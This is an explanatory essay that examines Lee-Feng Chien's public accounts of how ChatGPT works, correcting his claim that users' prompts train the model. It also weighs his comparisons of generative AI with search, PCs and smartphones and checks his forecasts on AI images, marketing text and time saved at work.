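# Lee-Feng Chien on ChatGPT and the significance of generative AI

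## Who Lee-Feng Chien is and how he explains ChatGPT

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's Taiwan office from 2006 to 2020. Since December 2022 he has explained to newspapers, radio listeners and conference audiences in Taiwan what ChatGPT is and what it will change. ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. It is the best-known example of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. It uses a language model, a program that learns from text to predict which words come next. Chien wrote his doctoral thesis on language models more than thirty years ago, and he gets the central idea right. But he makes a mistake about how ChatGPT learns, and one of his favourite conclusions relies on it.

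### Career and interests

Chien earned his doctorate at National Taiwan University in 1991 with research on Chinese language models, according to Taiwan AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025), a conference biography. From 1993 to 2006 he was a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. He then became Google's first employee in Taiwan, according to an earlier biography, Taiwan AI Academy's *生成式 AI 開啟的技術與產業革新* (2023). The office had more than 3,000 staff by the time he left.

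Since retiring from Google, he has sat on the boards of two Taiwanese AI companies, Appier and iKala, co-founded a fund that invests in young companies, and mentored many more. The Org's *Lee-Feng Chien* says he joined Appier's board in February 2019, when he still ran Google Taiwan. He also advises the government. The 2025 biography lists him as a member of the cabinet's Economic Development Committee, and a June 2026 press release calls him an adviser to it.

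These posts give Chien reasons to favor certain conclusions about AI. Appier and iKala earn more when companies buy AI, and an investor in start-ups does better if small firms can build on models they did not train. In a 2023 radio interview, Chien urged Taiwanese start-ups to expand abroad and cited Appier and iKala as examples of firms he had helped. Neither he nor the host mentioned that he sat on their boards. But his interests don't all favor the same conclusions. He first publicly described ChatGPT as a threat to large technology companies, and he had left one of the largest only two years before.

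Much of what Chien has said is available only in other people's words. TechNews' *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大* (2026) reprints a magazine's report of a talk. 數位時代's podcast *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 talk in a few sentences. 中央社's *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026) is a June 2026 press release from the medical university that had invited him to speak. Its writer compares his words to temple bells and drums, so some of the grander phrases may not be his. Chien also writes columns, including *AI人才缺口在哪* (2026), on the shortage of people who can design with AI.

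The best source for how he thinks ChatGPT works is *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代* (2023), a long radio transcript published in October 2023 by 台灣事實查核教育基金會, a Taiwanese fact-checking foundation. It runs question by question and keeps his hesitations and digressions. Like most live speech, it is imprecise in places. For example, he says the PC did not yet exist when his generation trained language models, although IBM had been selling one for a decade when he finished his doctorate.

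### The first reading, December 2022

Chien first gave his view of ChatGPT on 28 December 2022, four weeks after its release, in an interview with the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. In *Lee-Feng Chien, former Google Taiwan director*, Lin reported Chien's view that AI took a great leap forward in 2022, mostly in language models. The earlier breakthroughs he named were AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind team that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and BERT, a language model that Google launched in 2018. He said people grew scared when computers began to recognise objects and "freaked out" when computers began to converse naturally.

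He described ChatGPT as a "firepower display" by OpenAI. He thought it was not yet a product and was unsuitable as a search engine, but that it already threatened the big technology companies, which he expected to pour resources into similar systems. A month later, Lin and Wu reported in *Appier on ChatGPT* that Appier also thought ChatGPT had a long way to go commercially. DIGITIMES's *News tagged ChatGPT* lists that article under 30 January 2023. Two days after that date, OpenAI announced a subscription at $20 a month, so Chien's remark that ChatGPT was not yet a product was soon out of date.

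The threat was real, at least as competition. Google built its own family of models, Gemini, and has had to compete to keep the people who make it. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reported the departure of Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, in June 2026. In August, *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years and that Demis Hassabis was stepping back from daily control of Google DeepMind. These departures are weak evidence of commercial harm, and Google was growing in Taiwan, where Chien used to run its operations. According to Focus Taiwan's *Google to expand Taiwan office space by 60% amid AI infrastructure push* (2026), Google's local partners were doing more of the work of developing its AI infrastructure.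 That fits another of Chien's 2022 claims, that Taiwan's makers of servers and other hardware would keep profiting because models need so much computing.

In that interview, Chien said the Turing test was no longer enough to judge whether a machine is intelligent. The test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, checks whether a person in conversation can tell a machine from a human. Chien thought AI now also had to "do the right things", and he said that teams at Stanford were working on a new standard. He did not name the project, but a likely candidate is HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers had released the month before. It scores language models on fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy. A new standard makes sense because a program can now talk fluently and still be wrong, and Chien's explanation of how ChatGPT works shows why that happens.

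### Guessing the next word

On the radio, Chien began with an unfinished sentence: "today's weather is very..." Most people think of "good" or "bad". A dictionary holds a vast number of words, but he says only those two come to mind because our mothers taught us, so past experience narrows the guess. If the sentence comes after words to the effect that a gale is blowing outside and the rain is pouring down, everyone says "bad". A language model makes this sort of guess using statistics on huge amounts of text instead of rules written by linguists.

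This is correct, and it is how the field understood language models when Chien was a student. Lin-shan Lee (李), in *Language Modelling*, a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, gives the classic use. A speech recogniser hears sounds that could be "the computer is listening" or "they come tutor is list sunny". The language model gives the first a higher probability, so the recogniser picks it. To get the probability of a whole sentence, multiply the probability of each word given the words before it:

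P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The last factor is the difficult one because almost no long run of words occurs twice. The early remedy was to look back only one word and count pairs. Lee and Chen (1995), in *A First Study on Statistical Chinese Language Models*, did this with a vocabulary of 58,362 words and about seven million words of text, and their program turned spoken syllables into the right Chinese characters 94.7% of the time. But that vocabulary allows some 3.4 billion pairs, so at least 99.7% of them never appeared in the text. A model that counts pairs also fails on Chien's own example, because it completes "today's weather is very..." using only the word "very" and can't take the gale and the rain into account.

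A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, is trained on a large share of the public web and other text, and can take in thousands of words of context at once. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often only part of a word. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in 2020 and whose successors it used to build ChatGPT, on about 300 billion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much text as Lee and Chen had. Chien exaggerates when he says that such models take in everything that has ever appeared on the web, since OpenAI discarded most of its web text because the quality was too low. He was surprised that a program for guessing words could answer questions.

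### Pandas, weights and the brain

Chien uses the example of recognizing pandas to explain how a program learns to guess well. He describes a network of points and lines, loosely modelled on the brain's nerve cells. Trainers show it a photograph labelled as a panda, then something that isn't a panda, then a dog. Each time, the network adjusts its weights until its answers match the trainers' labels. After a hundred million rounds, it can classify photographs that weren't in its training. The idea is much the same for articles.

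A weight is just a number on one of the lines. Each point multiplies the signals that reach it by the weights on their lines, adds up the results and passes on a new signal that depends on the sum. At the far end, a language model's network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the training text continues "today's weather is very bad" and the network gave "bad" a probability of 0.30. Its error is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would shrink the error, and moves each one a tiny step in that direction:

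new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If "bad" now gets 0.31, the error falls to 1.17. Training repeats this over the whole mass of text.

The panda example is misleading in one respect: unlike a panda, an article doesn't need a person to label it, because the next word is already on the page. This makes it possible to train on so much text. Chien also says that a network taught this way ends up making no mistakes, but a few minutes later he says, correctly, that its answers are probabilities and aren't guaranteed to be right. He says ChatGPT may well be right if asked for Taiwan's richest person. If asked for the ten richest, it will make names up, because hardly any article lists them, and if asked for a hundred, it will make up a hundred. Training rewards continuations that are likely in the text, and a false name can be a likely continuation. In the June 2026 press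 release, Chien still calls AI a "probability model" in which occasional errors are normal.

He is further off when he compares GPT-3's size with the brain's. He says GPT-3 has 175 billion points and lines together, about the capacity of the human brain. The 175 billion figure is right, but it is the number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights on lines. The closest thing in the brain to a weighted line is a synapse, where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. In *Total Regional and Global Number of Synapses in the Human Brain Neocortex* (2001), Yong Tang and colleagues examined the brains of five young men and estimated an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

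164 trillion ÷ 175 billion ≈ 940

So the brain has more than 900 times as many connections as the model, even without counting those beneath the neocortex. Chien may have meant nerve cells, of which the brain has about 86 billion. That number is close to the model's, but he would then be comparing the brain's cells with the model's connections. Even an equal number of synapses and weights would prove little about capacity, because a synapse's behaviour changes from moment to moment, while a weight is a single stored number.

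### Who teaches ChatGPT?

Chien divides the making of ChatGPT into three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model is trained on text from across the web, "good and bad", and learns swear words along with everything else. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller and cleaner set of texts. He calls the last stage prompting and thinks it matters most.

A prompt is the instruction and background that a user gives a model. To show why it matters, Chien gives the example of asking what to have for breakfast. ChatGPT may well suggest a hamburger, he says, because most of its training text is in English. If you add that you live in Taiwan and avoid greasy food, the suggestion changes, because the extra words change which continuation is likely, as in the earlier example of the gale and the rain. He also recommends spelling out steps, such as telling the model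 to attend first to the heat and then to the ingredients when asking for cooking advice. He compares this to giving the model a fishing rod instead of a fish.

He then makes a different claim in the radio transcript, that people all over the world have been teaching ChatGPT through their prompts, so it now knows far more than it did at first. When the host asks whether its 200 million users have all become its teachers, Chien answers, "Exactly." He adds that some teach it badly, which might be why people complain that it has got stupider.

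ChatGPT does not work like this, because its weights, the numbers that it uses to process a prompt, change only during training. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves them unchanged, so every user's prompt goes through the same weights. The model can seem to learn within a conversation because the program feeds the earlier messages back in with each new one. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI emphasized that GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. What the model picks up this way is lost when a new conversation starts. Later versions of ChatGPT can keep notes about a user, but the program puts those notes into the prompt too.

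Chien is still partly right, because OpenAI can train later models on users' conversations unless they opt out. The company decides when to do this and which data to include. ChatGPT more likely got stupider in 2023 because OpenAI had replaced its underlying models with new versions. *AI讓我們八十分才算及格*, a written summary of the interview by Wu (吳) and Chang (張), repeats without question the mistaken claim that a network's weights adjust through interaction with its users.

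The teachers whom Chien leaves out are the ones OpenAI paid. Long Ouyang and colleagues described the method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), and OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that it had used much the same one. About forty contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model to give any answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B came out as

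1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Finally they adjusted the language model's weights so that its answers scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

When Chien says that OpenAI's designers found a way for ChatGPT to learn how to answer questions, he may be partly remembering this work and treating it as a form of prompting. The omission matters because he most admires how well ChatGPT talks. Pretraining on the web does not by itself produce a patient conversational partner, and the contractors' rankings did much to make ChatGPT one. Chien says that the big companies' systems were all about equal at answering questions, but that ChatGPT's ability to talk astonished scientists at Google and Microsoft. He expects that ability to let people operate computers by talking or writing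 in ordinary language.

Chien's favourite conclusion, that computers have only now earned their Taiwanese name 電腦 ("electric brain"), is less sound. He says the old machines gave back what people put in, while a large language model is a brain because it improves as people use it. But the ChatGPT that a listener in Taipei used that evening had the same weights after the conversation as before it.

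## His comparisons with search, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone

Chien once ran Google's Chinese-language search worldwide, and the search engine was one of the first things he compared ChatGPT with. He has since compared generative AI with the PC, the internet, the smartphone and the California gold rush. He mostly uses these comparisons to work out who will profit from AI and whether Taiwan will be among them.

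### Search

In December 2022, Chien called ChatGPT unsuitable as a search engine because its answers were not current, lacked order and gave no sources, as Lin reported. These criticisms were all fair. OpenAI's training text stopped in 2021, and the program could not look anything up.

Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, made a bolder prediction the day after ChatGPT's release, writing that Google might be "only a year or two away from total disruption". Hearing (2023) reports his reasoning in *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*. He argued that AI would make the search results page, where Google makes most of its money, unnecessary. Even if Google caught up in AI, it couldn't fully use the technology without wrecking its own business. Buchheit expected the old search engine to keep gathering links in the background while an AI summarized them for the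 user.

Buchheit was right about how AI would use search, but his assumption that AI summaries would drive out the advertisements has so far been wrong. Microsoft's Bing began to work this way in February 2023, Google put AI summaries above its results in May 2024, and ChatGPT got its own web search that October. In each case a search program finds pages, other software puts their text into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links. According to Alphabet's annual reports, Google's search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. It grew again in 2025.

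Google reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022. Three years later, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared its own, according to Stratechery's *Digital Assistants*, a list of articles by the analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson thought Gemini 3 looked like the best model available and argued that OpenAI needed advertising to beat Google. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. The two companies' products have become more alike, as Google now answers questions and ChatGPT searches the web. Chien's view that ChatGPT threatened the big companies without being a search engine has held up better than Buchheit's, although the defects Chien listed lasted less than two years.

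In the 2023 radio interview *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代* (國立教育廣播電臺), Chien agrees with the host that ChatGPT is not a search engine, but then tells listeners to think of it as an "advanced search engine". He means that a search engine finds pages and leaves the user to read them, while ChatGPT has probably seen articles that answer the question and gives the user a digest.

Chien's comparison with search describes well what people use ChatGPT for, but it is misleading about how the 2023 program worked. A search engine keeps copies of pages and can point to the one it used. A model on its own has no stored page to consult, which helps explain the invented lists of rich people. Chien recognizes part of this, since he says such a list has to come from a database. He also warns listeners not to trust ChatGPT for information about trains from Taipei to Kaohsiung.

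Both examples are now dated, because a chatbot that can search can find a timetable or a published rich list. It may still misread the page or pick an old one, so Chien's advice to check still applies. In his October 2026 column, he writes that answers now appear at the press of a button and that what matters is getting AI to finish a task. He calls this change "Answers to Actions".

### From calculator to conversation

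Chien begins his comparison with older computers by saying that people in mainland China call a computer a 計算機, or "calculating machine", while people in Taiwan call it a 電腦, or "electric brain". He thinks, but isn't sure, that the computer scientist and novelist Chang Shi-kuo (張系國) chose the Taiwanese word, and did so because a brain can learn.

The word 電腦 ("electric brain") probably did not refer to learning at first. Newspapers called computers "electronic brains" in the 1940s, when the machines could do little except fast arithmetic. People in mainland China also say 電腦 in everyday speech, and Taiwanese universities still teach courses with 計算機 ("calculating machine") in the title. The real change is that programmers used to write a computer's rules by hand, whereas training now finds a model's weights from examples.

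He is more convincing about conversation. He thinks ChatGPT's real advance was that people could operate it in their native language. The host, who studied humanities, says she had expected to need a programming language. Chien replies that people will skip programming languages and tell the computer what to do, and that from now on every kind of computer will use human language. Lin and Wu report in *Microsoft Taiwan GM* that Sean Pien, the head of Microsoft Taiwan, made a similar comparison in March 2023, likening generative AI to the move from typed DOS commands to graphical interfaces.

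The prediction is closest to true in programming, where people now describe the software they want and a model writes it. It is also coming true on phones. Apple's Siri has taken spoken requests since 2011, but for years it handled only the kinds its designers had planned for. Stratechery's *Big Tech and AI* notes a deal to make Google's Gemini central to Siri. Siri's age also shows that Chien exaggerates when he suggests that people could never talk to a machine before. Conversation has not replaced buttons, because typing a sentence is a slow way to crop a photograph or choose a train seat.

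Chien also expected customers to talk to momo, Taiwan's largest online shop, as they talk to a shopkeeper. By June 2026 he was thinking about AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. *簡立峰：哆啦A夢在路上，快來了！台灣少子化有解，但錯過這波就錯過黃金十年* (傅, 2026) reported a talk in which he said advertisers may have to aim at agents instead of people. If that happens, customers will talk to their own agent instead of the shop.

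### The internet and the barrier to entry

Chien traces AI back to the internet through two developments. First, computing moved from desktop PCs to cloud data centres with thousands and then millions of machines. Second, the services that ran there collected enormous amounts of data. This gave internet companies the computing power and data that AI needs. Chien credits scientists with the breakthroughs but says the internet created the conditions for them.

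He infers from this that new companies face a barrier to entry. Only companies that already run huge internet services can collect enough text, and he counts fewer than ten in the world that can run a search engine on that scale, most of them American or Chinese. They also need about 10,000 AI chips and $10 million for each training run, which may turn out badly and have to be repeated. He concludes that only a few American companies can train such a model.

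OpenAI had no search engine when it built ChatGPT. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away. The Google researchers who invented the network's design had published it in 2017. OpenAI mainly lacked computing power, which Microsoft supplied. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had no search engine either.

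The barrier is better described as money. Chien's figure of $10 million was too low for the best models in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. 數位時代 reported that in November 2026 Chien himself used Anthropic as an example of a model builder that needs vast capital. Anthropic had just priced its initial public offering and was due to start trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

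His argument about China has held up less well. He says that over 70% of the web is in English and about 2% in Chinese, and that Baidu, China's main search engine, searches only Chinese pages. He concludes that Chinese models will be short of data. Common Crawl's counts put English at a little under half and Chinese at about 5%. Even if his figures were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a company in China can train on English text.

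In March 2023, Chien said that many models covered Chinese and that different languages posed them no great difficulty, since a model can treat each as a system of tokens (Lin and Lu, *Former Google director sees long-term needs for Taiwan to cultivate large language models*). He says much the same in the radio interview to explain why American companies can serve the whole world. The same reasoning implies that companies elsewhere can serve American users.

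DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, is the obvious counterexample. It has no search engine. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, describes training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia chips, and prices the work as if it had rented them:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million

That figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. Still, it is about half of what Chien said a training run costs, and the run used a fifth as many chips as he cited. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they are only months behind the best American models. Baidu was early with a chatbot, as Chien noted, but soon lost ground to Chinese rivals that had no comparable search engine.

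Computing power is the part of the barrier Chien described that still exists in China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the restrictions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was the chip restrictions, not money.

In March 2024, Chien told a forum that "the real oil is data, and semiconductors are just a conduit", according to the Taipei Times. His evidence was that data companies such as Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were among the most valuable in the world. Apple fits that list poorly, since it earns most of its money from devices. In June 2024, Nvidia, which designs chips, briefly became the world's most valuable company.

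He makes a better argument for the value of data in the November 2026 talk. He says established Taiwanese companies have years of records that AI start-ups cannot easily get, so start-ups should work with those companies. The records are valuable because they are not on the open web, where DeepSeek or anyone else could copy them.

### What Japan missed

Chien uses Japan as a warning that too much success can hold a country back. Its older industries were so profitable that they grew dull, he says, and it admitted few immigrants who might have started new ones. When the internet arrived, the ageing country had too few young people to take it up. Japan then missed cloud computing and big data as well. Even Line, a messaging service that Taiwanese people think of as Japanese, was created by a Korean company. It has roughly 200 million users, far fewer than the billion he thinks a global service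 needs.

Chien is roughly right about the outcome, but his explanation is shaky. South Korea, like Japan, had few immigrants, yet it produced Line and Coupang, an online retailer that Chien says is seven times the size of momo. Germany had many immigrants, but he can think of only one German internet company, Foodpanda. Ageing better explains the outcome in Japan and Germany. But Chien also says that hardly any country except the United States and China built large internet companies, and if nearly every country failed to do so, Japan's failure needs no special explanation.

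Japan did not ignore the internet either. In 1999, eight years before the iPhone, the phone company NTT Docomo launched i-mode, which brought email and websites to mobile phones. Tens of millions of Japanese people used it, but it never did well abroad. Chien describes something similar in Taiwan. In 數位時代's account of the November 2026 talk, he recalls that Taiwan had some of Asia's leading internet services more than twenty years ago, but foreign teams came in and "we did not go out".

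Chien's practical advice doesn't depend on his theory about immigrants. He tells Taiwanese start-ups to treat Japan as part of their market from early on, because it is close, has been slower to digitize and, by his estimate, has ten times Taiwan's purchasing power. He thinks Taiwan is following Japan twenty or thirty years behind, and he wants it to use AI to make up for its shrinking workforce.

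### Phones, PCs and "brains"

Many people have compared ChatGPT with the iPhone. Rowan Curran, a Forrester analyst, did so within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, in VentureBeat's *Why this ChatGPT moment harks back to the original iPhone*. TechRadar's *Nvidia says ChatGPT is AI's 'iPhone moment', but I'm not convinced* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same comparison. Pien compared generative AI with the spread of smartphones. Taiwan News reported that Shawn Wen, the Taiwanese co-founder of the London company PolyAI, told a podcast that ChatGPT was more of a marketing breakthrough than a technical one. His view is compatible with the iPhone comparison, since the first iPhone was not the first smartphone.

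Even people who like the comparison disagree about it. Altman says AI is still waiting for its iPhone moment, according to 9to5Mac's *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman*. Benedict Evans, a former partner at the investment firm a16z, thinks AI is as big as the internet or the smartphone but no bigger, as 李 reported in *現在仍是「AI時代的1997年」* (2026).

In his own smartphone comparison, Chien says Taiwan was a great PC maker but missed out on smartphones because PCs had gone so well. He expects AI to give Taiwan another chance because computing power will spread into PCs, phones, drones and other devices. As signs of this, he mentions that Asus was already promoting the idea of an "AI PC" and that the chip designer MediaTek had announced it could run a language model on a phone chip.

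"Missed" is too strong, since the Taiwanese company HTC made the first Android phone in 2008, Foxconn assembles iPhones and TSMC makes their main chips. But Taiwan failed to keep a leading phone brand and never owned the software. Its recovery has also come from a different area than the one Chien stressed in 2023. The strongest models run in data centres, so the large orders have been for AI servers, which he pointed to in the Taipei Times report of March 2024. According to TechNews, he said in July 2026 that some Taiwanese companies had moved from manufacturing into integrating whole systems, where margins are higher.

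In the radio interview, he made another comparison with phones. He said people used to choose apps, but in future they would choose "brains", which might be Taiwanese, American or Chinese, or made for education, law or medicine. He reasoned that models were getting smaller, and that companies afraid of handing their data to ChatGPT would want to train their own.

Companies can now do this with open-weight models. Taiwan's science council took the route he recommended when it adapted a model from the American company Meta for traditional Chinese. But most people don't use a collection of specialized models the way they use phone apps. Unlike an app, a general model can do many jobs, so a specialist product is often the same model with different instructions and tools. Anthropic's Claude for Financial Services, one of Chien's examples from June 2026, is one such product.

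### Selling shovels

Chien said in March 2023 that Nvidia wants to be the Microsoft of AI, commenting on its plan to offer AI as a service with cloud companies. He argued that hardware needs a software platform once it reaches a certain level, and that the platform business has lower risks and higher margins. Lin and Lu also report his point that developers take a long time to learn new tools, so a chip needs a complete set of them to succeed.

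This explains much of Nvidia's strength. Programmers have written for its CUDA software since 2007, and switching to another chip takes them time, much as leaving Windows did. But unlike Microsoft, which sold Windows to run on other companies' machines, Nvidia gives CUDA away to sell its own chips. Its largest customers can also design chips themselves. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Thompson lists Nvidia among the companies that Google threatens.

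Chien prefers to compare Taiwan's position to the gold rush. He says the whole world is mining for AI and Taiwan sells the shovels. In California, most miners found nothing, while the people who sold them tools got rich. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and other Taiwanese companies build the servers that use them.

Selling the shovels, in this case chips, has been extremely good business so far. Taiwan's stock market was worth NT$134 trillion in June 2026, about three times its value at the end of 2022, according to a press release from 中央社. But the comparison with shovels hides how few companies can make these chips and how few buy most of them. Chien worried about the small number of sellers in March 2024, when he called Taiwan's reliance on "one single company" a top risk. TSMC's market value was then close to the island's annual GDP.

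By June 2026 he had added the condition that the shovels must be efficient and cheap, because they won't sell if the miners can't make a living. Chien connects this with agents, which use far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. If an agent uses two million tokens on a task, at $5 per million, the task costs $10. That is little for work that would take a financial analyst an afternoon, but far too much for choosing a restaurant. Chien therefore expects agents to pay off first in highly paid office work.

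## His figures and forecasts on the pace of change

Chien supports many of his claims with numbers, usually without naming a source, though some are easy to trace. His forecast about marketing text comes from the research firm Gartner (2023), but he put its date five years too late. The estimate he agreed with, that AI would affect 300 million jobs, comes from the bank Goldman Sachs. His own boldest forecast was about what AI would fail to do in his lifetime, and the testable parts of it proved wrong within two years.

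| Year | Forecast | Chien's own? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly all images are machine-made within three years | Yes | Wrong |
| 2023 | Machines write 30% of marketing text by 2030 | Repeated, with a changed date | On course, by indirect evidence |
| 2023 | AI frees about 30% of office workers' time | No source given | Far off on average |
| 2023 | Nine tenths of human abilities stay out of AI's reach in his lifetime | Yes | Wrong on reasoning, planning and mathematics |
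| 2026 | The Taiwanese public feels the effect of agents within months | Yes | Unclear |
| 2026 | AI mediates 90% of business purchasing by 2028 | Repeated | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Every child can call up an Einstein-level tutor within four years | Repeated | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Taiwan's best opportunity is gone in five years | Yes | Not yet due, and hard to test |
| 2026 | Drug development takes five years instead of ten | No source given | Too early to check |

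### Users, training runs and images

In the October 2023 radio interview, Chien said that ChatGPT had reached 200 million users within a few weeks. The total is plausible, but the speed is not, since the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. OpenAI's count of weekly users, a stricter measure than the number of people who have ever tried ChatGPT, reached 100 million in November 2023 and 200 million only in August 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT has doubled its weekly active users to 200 million*.

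ChatGPT has since grown far beyond his figure. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced in July that it had passed 1 billion active users. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. More than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Advertising helps cover the cost of serving the others.

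Chien's figure of $10 million for one training run is far too low for GPT-4 and closer to the cost of GPT-3. The computing company Lambda estimated in 2020 that training GPT-3 on rented chips would cost about $4.6 million.

Chien's 15 billion AI images come from Everypixel's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, an estimate that a company in the stock-photo business first published in August 2023. It adds up the output of DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, in that order:

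0.92 + 0.96 + 1.00 + 12.59 ≈ 15.5 billion

The last number is by far the largest and the least certain. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and run it at home, so nobody can count all the pictures people make with it. Everypixel looked at Stable Diffusion-based models on three popular websites and assumed that people used them much as they used Midjourney. Its estimate for more than 11 billion of the images depends on that assumption.

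The comparison with Instagram also comes from Everypixel, which put the 15 billion AI images at a third of all the images ever uploaded there. Chien added that AI images might equal Instagram's total by the end of 2023. That would have required another 30 billion images. At Everypixel's average of 34 million a day, the rest of the year would have added about 5 billion. The rate was rising, but it would have had to be about six times that average.

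He then began a sentence about what would happen in three years. The host finished it with "all machine-generated", and Chien agreed that this was about right. The three years ended in October 2026. ChatGPT alone now makes 1.5 billion images a week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a news brief that a language model wrote from Fry's remarks. That is about 214 million a day, six times Everypixel's average for all the programs together. But people still take far more pictures than all the image generators make. Facebook's users were already uploading 350 million photos a day in 2013.

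Chien would be closer to the truth if every photo retouched by a phone's software counted as machine-made. In the same interview, he mentions beauty filters on phone cameras as AI that people already use. But by that definition, his forecast had largely come true before he made it.

### Marketing text and working time

Chien said that machines wrote 2% of marketing text in 2023 and would write 30% by 2030. The host was surprised that the figure was so low, and he called it a conservative estimate. Gartner's original forecast, made at a conference in May 2023, was bolder, predicting that machines would generate 30% of outbound marketing messages from large organizations by 2025. *How Tech Marketing Teams Are Capitalizing on Generative AI*, by the Gartner analysts Mitchell and Antin, puts the starting point at less than 2% in 2022. Chien, or whoever he got it from, moved the date from 2025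 to 2030 and broadened the forecast from large organizations' outbound messages to all marketing text.

It is hard to say whether Gartner was right, because surveys tend to measure how many firms use AI, not how much of their text it writes. Gartner (2025) surveyed 418 marketing leaders between July and September 2024, and 27% said their organizations made little or no use of generative AI in campaigns. Chien's version looks safer, because new websites as a whole have reached his level four years before his date. In May 2026, FlowingData (2026) discussed a study that found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on about a third of them. However, a website is not a marketing message, and "assisted" may mean only that a model corrected the grammar.

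Chien hoped the share would stay below 30%, because he took a 30% share to mean that 30% of people might lose work, but that doesn't follow. He also expected marketing to become more personal, and a firm that writes a different message for every customer needs much more text.

The host brought up the figure of 300 million white-collar jobs. Chien agreed with the number but insisted that AI would affect these jobs, not replace them. His description is closer to the original estimate than many retellings are. The Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote in March 2023 that AI could expose "the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs" to automation. They went through the tasks in more than 900 occupations and added up the exposed parts. If ten people could each hand 30% of their work to a machine, that counts as three jobs, even though all ten still have most of their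 work to do. The estimate covers all kinds of occupations and has no date.

Chien added that people in these jobs might get 30% of their day back. This is within Goldman Sachs's range for exposed occupations, where AI could take over between a quarter and half of the workload. So far the savings are much smaller. The best evidence is a survey that asks American workers how many more hours they would have needed without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.4% of all working hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the spring of 2026.

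Those averages include people who never use it. Users alone saved 5.4% of their hours in November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. That is about two hours in a 40-hour week, while Chien's 30% would be twelve. By the spring of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults were using it for work in a given week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which allows a rough update:

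2.17% ÷ 39.2% ≈ 5.5%

So the total seems to have risen because more people use AI, while each of them saves about as much time as before. But the survey's highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so a person who saved twelve hours ticks the same box as one who saved five. The survey probably misses some of the largest savings, including those of programmers who now leave whole tasks to agents.

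Chien was right about how widely AI would spread. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers use it. They also found that measures of exposure explain only about half of the variation in who adopts it, which is a good reason not to read the 300 million figure as a forecast.

### One tenth of human abilities

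Near the end of the radio interview, the host asked what people could still do better than AI. Chien answered that ChatGPT could not reason or plan, that decisions were difficult for it, and that its mathematical ability was accidental. He guessed that language models could handle perhaps a tenth of human abilities. He said other methods might handle the rest within a few years, or never. He assumed it wouldn't happen in his lifetime, and added that he hoped to live a long time.

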